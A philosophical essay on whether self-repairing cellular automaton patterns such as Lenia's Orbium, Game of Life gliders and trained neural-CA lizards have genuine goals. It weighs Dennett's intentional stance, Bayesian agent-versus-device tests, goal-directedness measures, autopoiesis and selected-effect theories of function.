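An Orbium is close to the simple thermostat. Its cells respond the same way to a raised neighbourhood average whether a mask or extra matter caused it. The name "agnosiophobia", fear of the unknown, therefore suggests a distinction that is absent from the cells' responses.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a further test, the unity condition. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs. The description "it wants food" covers all and only these cases, and no single chemical mechanism does. A simple thermostat fails the test because one switching mechanism covers every case in which we would say it wants the room warmer. An Orbium's recoveries are more varied, and its update rule doesn't cover only the recoveries, since the same rule also produces deaths and explosions. But "the disturbed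 state was still in the basin" covers exactly the recoveries without mentioning a goal.

### Self-repair in the Game of Life

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, explains what it means for such a regularity to exist. One of his examples is a picture of 900 black and white dots that form five vertical bars, with random errors added. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, but if there are few errors, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer. A pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

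Dennett's next example is the Game of Life. Its physical level contains only cells that switch on and off without moving, and its design level contains eaters and moving gliders. One can predict, without calculating a single cell, that an eater will repair itself after absorbing a glider, though stray debris could break the eater and make the prediction wrong. Dennett describes this self-repair, his closest example to Lenia, at the design level and without ascribing a goal. He reserves the intentional stance for a much larger pattern, a computer built from gliders and eaters that plays chess against itself and might take up 10¹³ cells. To predict its next move, one can either calculate trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps or work out a good move for White.

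In any deterministic automaton, the rule and the starting grid together determine the whole history, and they are usually a far shorter description than a list of every cell at every step. A description in terms of goals is therefore unlikely to be much shorter than the rule and starting grid, but it can save computation. On a grid of 100 by 100 cells, 2,000 steps of Lenia require 20 million cell updates, each with its own weighted average, whereas "it will turn left" requires almost no computation. But "contact on the right makes it turn left" saves just as much, so talk of goals has to improve on this sort of description rather than on the update rule.

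### Do goals depend on the observer?

If goals exist only where they help with prediction, they seem to depend on who is predicting. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this objection with a story about Martians who know physics so well that they can predict every human movement from particles alone. They don't need the intentional stance, so to them humans would apparently have no beliefs or desires. Anyone with a computer can similarly predict what a Lenia pattern will do by running Lenia's rules, without referring to goals.

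Dennett replies that observers are free to take the intentional stance or not, but how well it works is an objective fact. Suppose a Martian predicts the exact finger movements with which a broker orders 500 shares. Countless other movements, by other brokers, would have had the same effect on the market, and a Martian who doesn't see this has missed a real pattern. In another example, a woman hears from her husband on the telephone that he is bringing his boss to dinner, and she asks him to buy wine. A human listener predicts that a car will arrive within the hour carrying two people and a bottle of wine. The Martian can make the same prediction only by calculating every junction and near-collision along the way.

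Applied to Lenia, the reply shows that there is a pattern, but not that the pattern is a goal. A Martian who followed each cell might not notice that the Orbium returns to the same shape after many different injuries, even though this is true whoever is watching. But we can state that fact completely without mentioning a goal.

Dennett also accepts that two interpretations can be equally good. Two people may bet on the same person's behaviour using different accounts of what she wants, and each may treat the other's successes as noise. If both make money in the long run, there may be no further fact about which account is right. Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how much realism this leaves, and proposes a stricter test, in which a system really has a pattern if a short program can translate the system's physical states into that pattern. Beni and Friston want a criterion that doesn't depend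 on an interpreter's convenience, and reserve human-like agency for systems that model what would happen if they acted differently.

### Agents against devices

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice of stance into a calculation. They consider a system that receives an input and produces an output at each step. A device hypothesis links inputs to outputs directly. An agent hypothesis specifies a goal and predicts that the system will usually take one of the best actions for reaching it. The two kinds of hypothesis start out equally probable, and Bayes' rule then gives

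P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g is the probability that the agent hypotheses, averaged together, assigned to the observed outputs, and M_d is the same for the device hypotheses.

They tested this with a triangle that moves through a small maze containing four coloured balloons. The devices respond only to what is in front of the triangle and to its last move. Each agent's goal is one of the balloons. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each side assigned to a path, so a lower number means a better prediction.

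| Path | Devices | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Indirect route to the blue balloon, 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Following walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Moving at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the direct route to the magenta balloon, the agents' probability was about 940 times the devices'.

The wall-following triangle is the example most like an Orbium near a mask. Orseau and colleagues say the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" predicts its path better than the tempting claim that it wants to avoid walls. However, avoiding walls wasn't one of the four goals they considered, so their calculation shows only that the triangle wasn't heading for a balloon.

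Adding the missing goal probably wouldn't have changed the result. With a wall in front, three of the four possible moves avoid it, so an agent with this goal would turn right with a probability of at most 1/3, and would do so ten times in a row with a probability of at most 1/59,049. The device hypotheses don't specify in advance which way the triangle will turn, but their predictions adjust after each turn, and their formula gives ten identical responses to the same situation a probability of 1/286. The goal predicts the turns less well because it doesn't specify how to avoid the wall. "Preserve your shape" has the same problem, since an Orbium could often do that by turning either way or by reversing.

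Whether a hypothesis counts as "cheaper" under the criterion can also depend on how one measures its complexity. Orseau and colleagues consider weighting devices by the length of the shortest program that produces their behaviour. A program can include a planner, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of that planner. If slow programs are also penalised, the penalty covers planning time for device hypotheses but not for agent hypotheses, and almost everything may look like an agent. The researchers suggest compensating with a heavier penalty on complicated goals.

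### The mouse and the marble

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better a goal predicts behaviour than chance does. They begin with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how desirable it is. For every level of success that a system could achieve, they find the most random behaviour that achieves it. This avoids assuming that anything with a goal must be good at reaching it. They then use the level that best predicts the system's actual behaviour. For a single decision, the score is

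MEG = average of [ln p(action) − ln(1/n)]

where p is the probability that this model gives to the action taken and n is the number of possible actions. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness.

In their example, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse, which goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best model also gives that move a probability of 0.8, so the average logarithm of its predicted probabilities is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. For random guessing, it is ln(1/2) = −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, which is one bit.

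A marble released to the left or right of the lowest point in a groove can replace the mouse, and getting nearer to that point can replace getting the cheese. The marble always rolls toward the lowest point, so it also scores 0.69. The measure therefore captures only half of the criterion, because it compares a goal with chance but not with an alternative explanation such as "marbles roll downhill".

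The score also depends on which outcomes one considers. In another experiment by MacDermott and colleagues, a simulated agent had to reach a goal area beside a cliff. When they enlarged the area, the best behaviour scored lower for the official goal of reaching it, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence of aiming. The same behaviour still scored highly for the narrower goal of reaching the nearest squares.

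### A goal for every deterministic system

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) ask which combinations of goals and beliefs are consistent with a system's behaviour. They describe the system by its policy, meaning how it would respond to any sequence of inputs. They model each combination as an imaginary environment in which success may or may not occur at each step. The combination fits the system if no other policy has a better chance of succeeding at least once in that environment. The environment represents what the system supposedly believes, and need not resemble the world it is in.

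Every deterministic policy is the single best one for some such environment, because we can always imagine a world in which the first departure from the system's actual behaviour makes success permanently impossible. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) gives the full mathematical treatment. An Orbium, a marble and a lectern can therefore all be interpreted as perfectly rational agents that believe they must do exactly what they do. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such an interpretation would ever be useful, and acknowledge that their framework can't yet identify the better ones.

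They also prove that a policy that involves chance can't be the single best one, because it is a mixture of deterministic policies that would do equally well. If the output includes every cell's value, the usual NCA lizard fails this condition because its cells skip updates at random. It would pass if every cell updated at every step, but that change has no obvious connection with having a goal.

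Preserving a shape fits this framework awkwardly, because the framework requires success only once. One could define success as being intact at step 2,000, but an experimenter would have chosen that step, and a creature that fell apart and re-formed just in time would count as a complete success.

### Dividing the grid

All three methods need information that a cellular automaton doesn't provide.

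| Method | What the user must supply |
|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | Finite sets of inputs and outputs, a set of goals, a set of device rules, and prior weights |
| MacDermott and colleagues | Which variables are decisions, a utility function or a set of target variables, and the ability to run other policies in the same environment |
| McGregor and colleagues | Finite sets of sensor values and actions, and the response to every possible input sequence |

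A Lenia simulation consists of a grid and a rule that treats every cell alike. Cool and colleagues point out that neither defines in advance where a creature begins and ends. If we count the active cells as its body, an Orbium takes in cells at the front and leaves others behind as it moves, so a cell can be part of the environment at one step and part of the agent at the next. The values of the body's cells would be both its actions and part of its next input. It's easier to treat a turn as the action, but an experimenter has to calculate the heading from the motion of the whole pattern. Running a different policy is also a problem, because the Orbium's rule and the present grid allow only one next step. To see what another turn would have done, someone has to rotate the creature by hand.

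Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, avoids this division in a proposal written specifically for cellular automata. Any finite set of cells, together with their states, counts as a structure. For each utility function u, which here ranks entire histories of the grid, Bayes' rule gives

P(u | structure) = P(structure | u) · P(u) / P(structure)

P(structure | u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximize u would have put that structure there. It should be high if the structure promotes u better than most alternatives. This excludes, as candidates for u, results that happen anyway, such as an increase in disorder.

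Oesterheld's approach doesn't require anyone to draw a boundary around the creature, but it makes every set of cells a candidate for having preferences, and a patch of 10 by 10 cells contains 2¹⁰⁰ sets. The approach relies on meaningless structures matching only utility functions that are indifferent between all outcomes. The prior probabilities are subjective and the paper leaves their exact form open, so the problem of deciding what the agent is becomes the problem of choosing these probabilities.

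### Where the two descriptions disagree

A simpler comparison needs only two descriptions of the Orbium and a record of which way it turns.

- Goal hypothesis: it turns to preserve its shape.
- Contact rule: contact on the right makes it turn left, and contact on the left makes it turn right.

Suppose a single masked region lies to the creature's right, with open space everywhere else. To make the goal hypothesis as precise as its rival, let it predict the smallest turn that keeps the creature safe. Both hypotheses then predict a left turn, say with probability 0.9. After 100 left turns, both have a likelihood of 0.9¹⁰⁰, so their ratio is still 1, and more trials of this kind will never favour either.

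Now add a second masked region on the left, placed so that a left turn takes the creature into it head-on, while going straight would only graze the first region. The contact rule still gives a left turn a probability of 0.9, but the goal hypothesis now gives it only 0.1. Each left turn makes the contact rule nine times more probable relative to its rival, and any other response does the reverse:

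odds for the contact rule = prior odds × 9^(left turns − other responses)

With even prior odds, four left turns in five trials would favour the contact rule by 9³ = 729 to 1, and only one left turn would favour the goal hypothesis by the same factor.

The trials have to test the goal hypothesis fairly. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts Kenton and colleagues' definition of agents as systems that would change their policy if they were aware that their decisions had different effects. Awareness matters here because, if the second region is beyond the reach of the creature's cells, even a creature trying to preserve its shape would have no reason to avoid turning left. In Lenia, the result of such a trial is known in advance, because under the update rule a region has no influence until it falls within the disc of a cell at or near the creature.

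The informative trials are therefore those in which the creature's cells already detect both regions. This complicates the contact rule, which has to predict the response to two contacts at once. The experimenter could fix that prediction beforehand, perhaps by adding the turns each region causes alone, and then look for arrangements in which the combined turn leads somewhere worse. The trials also have to differ from one another. Lenia is deterministic, so an exact repetition gives the same result, and headings one degree apart usually give nearly the same result. The probability of 0.9 reflects how rough the hypotheses are, not randomness in the creature.

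If the Orbium did avoid the worse region, a defender of the contact rule could add an exception for that arrangement, which would complicate the rule only slightly. But if new arrangements kept requiring new exceptions, "it turns to preserve its shape" would become the simpler description, and by the criterion the Orbium would have a real goal.

The published experiments don't report such a comparison. Cool and colleagues used regions of many shapes, some of them concave, so their 14,400 runs may well include turns that led somewhere worse. They report survival times and show sample paths, but don't separate out those turns. Someone could look for them by restarting the simulation just before each turn with the creature rotated the other way, and checking which direction was safer. The trained creatures of Hamon and colleagues escaped from some dead ends, but they had no information about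 an obstacle before touching it.

### Death at first contact, and the wrong colour

The goal hypothesis has more trouble explaining S1s, the creature that usually dies when it meets a masked region. If S1s acted to preserve its shape, it should turn away. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that S1s doesn't know the region is dangerous, or that it tries to turn but is too slow. Dennett allows for false beliefs, but only with an explanation of how a system with mostly true beliefs came to have them, and nothing in S1s supports such an explanation. He also notes that one can refute an interpretation by forcing its defenders to make increasingly far-fetched excuses.

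The description "contact at the front is lethal" explains the deaths without extra assumptions. If death at first contact has a probability of 0.9 under this description and 0.2 under the goal hypothesis, three deaths in sufficiently different trials favour the lethal-front description by 4.5³, or about 91 to 1. S1s could still have a goal and be very bad at reaching it, but under the predictive criterion, there is no reason to call a goal real if it never improves a prediction. The Orbium could still meet this criterion where S1s fails, even though their rules have the same general form.

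MacDermott and colleagues' measure, by contrast, can score consistent failure as highly as consistent success. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always finds it, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese. Likewise, a creature that always steered into the more dangerous of two regions would score as highly as one that always avoided it. The researchers mention that the measure could give such cases a negative score instead.

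The blue gecko survived its injury but healed into the wrong pattern, a green gecko. Suppose that "it wants to stay blue" gives a green result a probability of 0.1, "it wants to be a gecko of either colour" gives it 0.5, and a map of the two basins of attraction gives it 0.9. The map predicts the result best, though a single result is weak evidence. Saying that the gecko mistook itself for a green one would predict a blue result after injuries that leave the remaining cells in a more typically blue state, but the map predicts this too, without ascribing a belief to the gecko.

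Another possibility is that the gecko's goal changed when the damage occurred. Orseau and colleagues allow for such changes. In one of their tests, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned back towards another. Agents with a fixed goal scored 92.1, worse than the devices' 64.5 (lower is better), but agents that could switch goals scored 30.3. They give a switch at step t a probability of only about 1/(t + 1), so that goal changes can't be used to explain everything. A change of goal exactly when the damage came, at step 600, would therefore start with a probability of about 1 in 600, and specifying the new goal would lower it further.

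A change of goal should also change how a creature responds to later disturbances. If a Lenia creature turns permanently into another pattern but still has its old shape as a goal, later disturbances should sometimes help it return to that shape. If it repairs the new shape instead, the old goal no longer helps predict its behavior. Cool and colleagues don't report disturbing a transformed creature a second time. K4s sometimes collapses into an oscillating shape and then re-forms. This fits the goal of keeping its original shape, but it also fits a description in which the oscillating shape is a stage on the way back to the attractor.

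One wrong recovery wouldn't rule out a goal either, since Dennett allows for noise. If the blue gecko healed blue after 95 of 100 different injuries, "it wants to be blue" would predict its recovery fairly reliably, but the rival description "it usually heals in its old colour" would make the same predictions.

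## Self-maintenance and training history as sources of a goal

A map of the two basins predicts that the injured blue gecko will turn green, but it doesn't show whether turning green is a mistake. If a goal is something a pattern can fail to reach, it can't simply be whatever state the pattern settles into. One proposal bases the goal on how the pattern works now, and holds that its goal is to stay in existence because it exists only while it keeps rebuilding itself. Another bases the goal on the pattern's history, and holds that the goal is whatever effect led training or evolution to keep the rule.

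### Patterns that produce themselves

In the early 1970s, the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term autopoiesis, or self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces its own parts, including its boundary, and these parts interact to keep the network going. The standard example is a living cell, whose reactions make the membrane that holds the reacting molecules together. In *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (2014), the cognitive scientist Randall Beer compares a cell to a pressure vessel in which the gas reacts with the walls in a way that keeps them intact.

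Such a system is precarious, meaning that it would fall apart without its own upkeep. Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, distinguish systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility. Systemic fragility is the easiest to apply to a simulation. According to Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul (2024), in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, a system can be systemically fragile only if its identity emerges from an underlying material into which it can decay.

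An Orbium differs from the ball in syrup because damage can destroy it. Every point in the ball's state space represents the ball at some position, so a push can send it into the other dip but can't end its existence. Most states of a Lenia grid contain no Orbium, and damage can eliminate the pattern while leaving every cell of the grid in place.

Candle flames and soap bubbles can also cease to exist, so any difference that matters has to lie in how the pattern keeps itself going. Beer and colleagues described this in full for the glider in the Game of Life. They treat each update of a cell as a process whose product helps set the conditions for later processes. The glider's network has 352 processes and 5,912 links between them. Nothing in the glider depends on 32 of these processes, which only leave waste behind as it moves. The dead cells around the live ones also belong to the network,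 because a live cell in the wrong place there would spoil the next step. These dead cells serve as the glider's boundary.

A block also seems to qualify as autopoietic. Each of its four live cells stays alive because of the other three, and together they keep the surrounding cells dead. This is a problem for the view that autopoiesis is enough for a goal, because a motionless square would then have the goal of remaining a square. Beer and colleagues expect their method to work for other patterns in the Game of Life, but they don't yet know how to apply it to Lenia, where a continuous field would replace the list of processes.

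### What a glider survives

Maturana and Varela call the set of all interactions that a system can undergo without losing its identity its cognitive domain. The word "cognitive" is misleading, because a system needs no nervous system to have such a domain. A glider alternates between two forms, a wedge and a rocket, each with 24 cells immediately around it. To find the glider's cognitive domain, Beer tried all 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 ways of filling those cells around each form, and counted the glider as surviving if it was still a glider at the next step.

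| | Wedge | Rocket |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings it survives | 72,440 (1 in 232) | 22,496 (1 in 746) |
| Of these, it keeps its direction of travel in | 29,432 | 15,456 |
| It changes direction in | 43,008 (reversal) | 7,040 (right-angle turn) |

The surroundings a glider can survive fall into six classes, and all those in the same class leave the glider in the same state. Like the Lenia creatures, it often recovers its form but not its heading.

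A wedge that survives one step usually doesn't last much longer. When Beer let the surrounding cells follow the Game of Life rule from then on, with the rest of the grid empty, only 2,241 of the wedge's 72,440 survivable cases lasted beyond ten steps, or about one in 7,500 of all the surroundings tried. The glider is not unusually weak for a Life pattern. In *Resilient Life*, Cika, Cohen and colleagues (2020) disturbed many self-maintaining patterns in various ways and found that resilience was rare, although some structural features improved it.

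Beer argues that a glider's make-up divides its surroundings into those that are "good" and those that are "bad" for it, and that this division didn't exist before the glider did. We can say which surroundings destroy a glider without anyone supplying a ranking, but it doesn't follow that destruction is bad for it. Pushes on the ball in syrup also divide into those that move it over the hump and those that don't, and this division depends on the ball's position just as the glider's depends on its form. Cool and colleagues identify a creature's cognitive domain with the perturbations that leave it in its basin of attraction, and in that sense every attractor has a cognitive domain.

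Where the domain ends is also partly a choice. Beer and colleagues count a glider as destroyed if anything disrupts its organization, even briefly, and point out that the boundary would move if a glider that re-formed immediately counted as surviving. The Lenia creature K4s dies by the strict standard whenever it collapses into its oscillating shape, but survives by a looser one.

### Surviving and regulating

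The philosopher and cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo objected that autopoiesis distinguishes only between survival and disintegration, whereas living things can also be doing better or worse. An animal running short of water is still alive, but it drinks before the shortage kills it. Di Paolo uses the term adaptivity for an organism's capacity to regulate itself in relation to the limits of its survival, a capacity that a system that merely survives perturbations lacks.

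Beer replied that dynamics alone is enough for adaptivity, with no separate capacity needed. A glider's response to one disturbance changes its form, and its form affects which disturbances it can survive next. A glider in the wedge form can survive many more surroundings than one in the rocket form, so Beer treats the consequences of changing form as an implicit valuation.

This reply is too broad. The past of the ball in syrup also affects which pushes it recovers from, but the ball isn't managing its risk. At x = 0.9, it recovers from a push of 0.3 to the left. If an earlier push has left it at x = 0.2, the same push takes it over the hump.

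In later work on the glider, Beer and colleagues point out that its survival to the next step depends partly on cells it can't sense. These form a second ring of 32 cells, outside the 24 that touch the glider. Two identical gliders with identical immediate surroundings can therefore differ in whether they are about to die. Beer and colleagues conclude that adaptive behaviour doesn't require a system to detect the limits of its survival, and they cite simulations in which agents stayed alive by responding to a substitute signal. This is a fair point about organisms, which seldom detect danger itself, but adaptive behaviour of this kind still requires a signal and a response to it.

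Barandiaran and Moreno propose the stricter condition that an adaptive system must have a regulatory subsystem partly decoupled from the processes it regulates. For example, some bacteria swim towards sugar-like chemicals that they can't use as food, so the machinery that steers them must be partly separate from the machinery that digests food.

It is unclear whether a Lenia creature tracks how close it is to destruction in this way or only reacts. An Orbium turns most when it is disturbed near the lethal spots on its body, which looks like a graded response to danger. But the grading could also be a side effect of the basin's shape, like the slow recovery of the ball in syrup beside the hump, which isn't a warning signal.

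A version of the candle test could help settle this. An experimenter would look for a feature of the grid that tracks how close the Orbium is to dying, whatever the cause, and then alter it without changing the actual danger. If the Orbium turned sharply when it wasn't near death, that would be evidence of something like the bacterium's steering machinery. Nobody has reported such a feature. The trained creatures of Hamon and colleagues sense obstacles only by touch, so the contact that warns them also injures them. The hidden channels of a neural cellular automaton could more easily carry a separate warning signal, but the published repair experiments don't test for one.

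### A glider that needs coarse arithmetic

For some Lenia creatures, it isn't clear that self-maintenance belongs to the creature and its rule. Davis (2024), in *Non-Platonic Autopoiesis of a Cellular Automaton Glider in Asymptotic Lenia*, simulated a glider in the version of Lenia where each cell moves towards a target value. The glider lasted for the full 100 updates with a time step of 0.2, but disappeared sooner with a step of 0.17 or 0.26.

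The failure at 0.17 is surprising because shorter steps normally make a simulation more faithful to its equations. With shorter steps, the calculated path of the ball in syrup gets closer to the true one, and the ball still comes to rest at 1. Davis's glider, however, survives only if the steps are coarse enough. Making the grid too fine also destroyed it. Davis calls such patterns "non-Platonic" because they do not approximate an ideal glider in continuous space and time.

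Davis judged persistence by whether the total of the cell values stayed between 0.9 and 1.3 times its starting value. This test measured mass rather than form, but a glider that vanishes clearly fails it. In *Discretization-Dependent Dissolution of (Dis)Continuous Gliders* (2024), Davis found that Orbium doesn't depend on coarse steps in this way, while several other Lenia gliders do.

A defender of self-maintenance can answer that living cells don't produce the temperature they depend on either. That seems right, but anyone who says that the glider maintains itself still has to count the programmer's step size among the conditions it depends on. They therefore have to attribute the goal to a pattern in a particular program, not to a solution of Lenia's equations.

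### Attractors that dissolve, and the missing beneficiary

In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama (2025) extend the complaint that attractors leave no room for failure, arguing that if goals were simply attractors, the main goal of every living thing would be to die. They instead treat goals as transient attractors, which shape behaviour until the agent reaches them and then dissolve. They compare this to a ball on an elastic blanket, which changes the slopes around it as it rolls. In their account, all of an agent's goals ultimately serve to maintain its whole organization of habits and skills.

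They set three requirements for behaviour of this kind. The goal must start the behaviour or begin to shape it. The agent must be able to correct for disturbances or try another route along the way. The result must affect what the agent does next. After success it turns to something else, and after failure it adjusts its method, tries a new one or gives up.

An Orbium never finishes maintaining its shape, so self-maintenance could only be the overall goal that its other goals serve. Turning away from a masked region is a better candidate for a transient goal, because the turn begins when the region comes within reach and stops when the region is behind the Orbium. But failure has no consequence, since an Orbium that turns into another masked region reacts as it would have without the earlier encounter. Barandiaran and Rama call this sort of repetition blind, and give the example of a faulty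 washing machine that keeps running the same programme.

Even a system that met all these conditions might have nothing to gain. García-Valdecasas (2021) recounts in *On the naturalisation of teleology* that Maturana and Varela at first denied that autopoiesis involved purposes. They called living systems purposeless machines and held that purposes belong to an observer's descriptions. Varela later changed his mind, and a paper published after his death credits life with an intrinsic purpose. García-Valdecasas thinks that autopoiesis can't support this conclusion, because some chemical reactions speed up their own production, and so have its defining features, without being for anything. García-Valdecasas also holds that acting for a purpose means acting for a beneficiary, and we can't tell from self-maintenance who or what benefits.

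In *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*, Deacon and García-Valdecasas (2023) try to ground goals in self-maintenance. They call the fall of a stone and the dissolving of sugar terminal processes. These stop when no further change in the same direction is possible, and their end states don't satisfy any condition. Most self-organizing processes are not much closer to having a goal, because they use up what keeps them going. A whirlpool, for example, helps to empty the bath. Deacon and García-Valdecasas propose linking two such processes so that the waste of one is an ingredient of the other. Each process then limits the other and prevents it from running to its end, and the pair as a whole benefits.

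Lenia faintly resembles this, since growth and decay restrain each other, but neither feeds the other. A programmer could build a linked pair of processes into a simulation, but it would be as debatable as before whether the resulting pattern had interests of its own. Bedau's whirlpool also needs a beneficiary, and defining the beneficiary as whatever maintains itself would give it one.

### What training kept

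Selected-effect theories base a trait's purpose on its history. In the version that Barandiaran and Rama describe and reject, a trait's function is what it did in the past that led natural selection to keep it. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped ancestors survive, so the heart is for pumping. These theories allow a trait to fail at its function. A diseased heart that can't pump is still for pumping, because pumping is why animals have hearts.

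If training can play the role of natural selection, the theory can determine whether a neural cellular automaton's repair has a purpose. When programmers train a lizard pattern on damaged grids, they keep the changes to its network that improve repair, so the purpose of its repair is to restore the target picture, and a failure to heal is a malfunction. If a network was trained only to grow a pattern from a seed, any regrowth is a by-product, like the sound of a heartbeat. The colour-changing gecko was apparently never trained on damage, so healing green was not a malfunction.

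It is less certain that gradient descent is a form of selection. Natural selection works on a population of variants, some of which leave more copies than others, whereas gradient descent calculates how to improve a single network. A strict theorist could say that the voxel robots of Horibe and colleagues have functions, because artificial evolution produced their networks, and that the lizard has none. But it would be odd if whether a system has functions depended on the optimization method. Extending the theory to any process that keeps changes because of their effects avoids this, and seems consistent with the theory's reasoning.

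Even creatures found by search often have some history of selection. Chan discovered many of the Lenia creatures by interactive evolutionary computation, in which a person picks promising patterns and the computer varies them. Chan presumably kept patterns partly because they held together, but did not select them for avoiding masked regions. On a selected-effect view, then, an Orbium's persistence might have a purpose while its steering has none. The creatures of Hamon and colleagues are more like the trained lizard, because the search that found them rewarded getting past obstacles.

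Gliders in the Game of Life have the least history of all. Beer (2020), in *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, studied how the number of gliders changes on grids that start at random, and explained it by the rates at which gliders arise, persist and break up. The gliders still present after a long time are the ones that nothing has destroyed. This is a kind of sorting, but sorting alone doesn't give the survivors a goal. When the soft pebbles on a beach wear away, the hardness of the remaining ones serves no purpose.

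### Two identical rules

Suppose that programmers train a lizard on damaged grids and save the network as a file of 8,000 numbers, and that a random number generator independently produces the same file. This is possible, but it will never happen in practice. With simpler rules, such a match is plausible. A rule like Conway's has only 18 yes-or-no entries, one for each state of the cell with each possible number of live neighbours, so there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 such rules. A random choice would produce the Game of Life about once in that many tries.

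Lizards grown from the two files will match in every cell at every step if they start from the same seed and the same cells skip their updates. If the same leg is cut off both, it will grow back on both, and the grids will still match throughout. By a selected-effect theory, though, only the trained lizard's regrowth has a purpose.

A defender can accept this, since a perfect forgery of a banknote also differs from a real one only in where it came from. History also explains why there is a rule that restores lizards, which the dynamics can't. In one building the rule exists because training rewarded restoring them, while in the other it arose by luck. If both lizards fail to heal after some unusual cut, the defender can say that the trained one has malfunctioned, while the other has only done what its rule does.

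The critic can strengthen the objection by changing the story. Suppose the owner of the random file overwrites it with a copy of the trained one. No bits change, but if purpose depends on history, the lizard's repair now has a purpose. Or suppose the owner keeps the random file and deletes thousands of others because only this one heals its lizard. Healing has now been a reason for keeping the rule, so the repair seems to have gained a purpose because some unrelated files were deleted.

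These results are strange if a goal is supposed to help explain what the lizard does next, because the weights and the present grid explain the regrowth equally well in both buildings. They are much less strange if the purpose explains only why those weights are there. The thought experiment is therefore compatible with selected-effect theories as accounts of why something exists, but it counts against using them to show that one lizard is pursuing an end and its twin is not. Self-maintenance theories apply equally to both twins, which is an advantage if goals are supposed to show in behaviour. However, they give no grounds for calling an outcome wrong merely because it differs from the target picture.

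Deacon and García-Valdecasas raise a different objection to relying on selection, which is that ends can't first come from natural selection because it needs organisms that reproduce, and reproduction takes work that already serves an end. A neural cellular automaton avoids this difficulty because it can improve without reproducing. The programmers' computer does the copying and adjusting, but that work serves the programmers' own end.

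### The pattern's target or the designer's

The heart got its function from natural selection, without anyone choosing it. Selection kept hearts that pumped because their owners survived and had offspring, so the heart's function is tied to the good of the animal. Training a lizard pattern creates no such tie, because the error score measures how much the grid differs from an image the programmers picked. The pattern's survival counts only because that image happens to contain a lizard.

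Training could give a pattern a response that works against its self-maintenance. Programmers could train a lizard to vanish when someone cuts it, by comparing every damaged grid with a blank one. If the training worked, vanishing would be the purpose of the response under a selected-effect theory, but under a self-maintenance theory the lizard would have destroyed itself. Some cells in the body also destroy themselves on a signal, but the rest of the body benefits, whereas only the programmers would benefit from the lizard's vanishing. The target would be theirs, and it is hard to see how an ordinary lizard's target could be any more its own, since the main difference in training is which image the programmers use for comparison.

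A goal can arguably come from someone else and still belong to the one who has it. Breeders selected sheepdogs for herding, for example, and a sheepdog may be very keen to herd. Herding matters to the dog in ways that connect with the rest of its life. If the sheep escape, the dog runs after them, tries another angle or gives up in frustration. Barandiaran and Rama argue that goals typically don't matter to machines in this way, because failing to meet a designer's goal has no consequences for the machine. A lizard pattern that doesn't regrow a leg stays three-legged, but nothing else about it need get worse.

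In the variant of Flow-Lenia where patterns waste away unless they touch food, losing its shape could matter more to a creature, because damage could keep it from reaching food. Plantec and colleagues argue that evolutionary pressure in Flow-Lenia comes from inside the simulation, as patterns maintain themselves by competing or cooperating with others. The programmers set the food and the rate of decay, but they don't compare the resulting patterns with a picture. If creatures there evolved self-repair, it would help them persist, and selection would have preserved it for that reason, without anyone having chosen it as a target. To test this, someone would have to damage creatures from early and late in a long run and compare how well they recover and feed afterwards.
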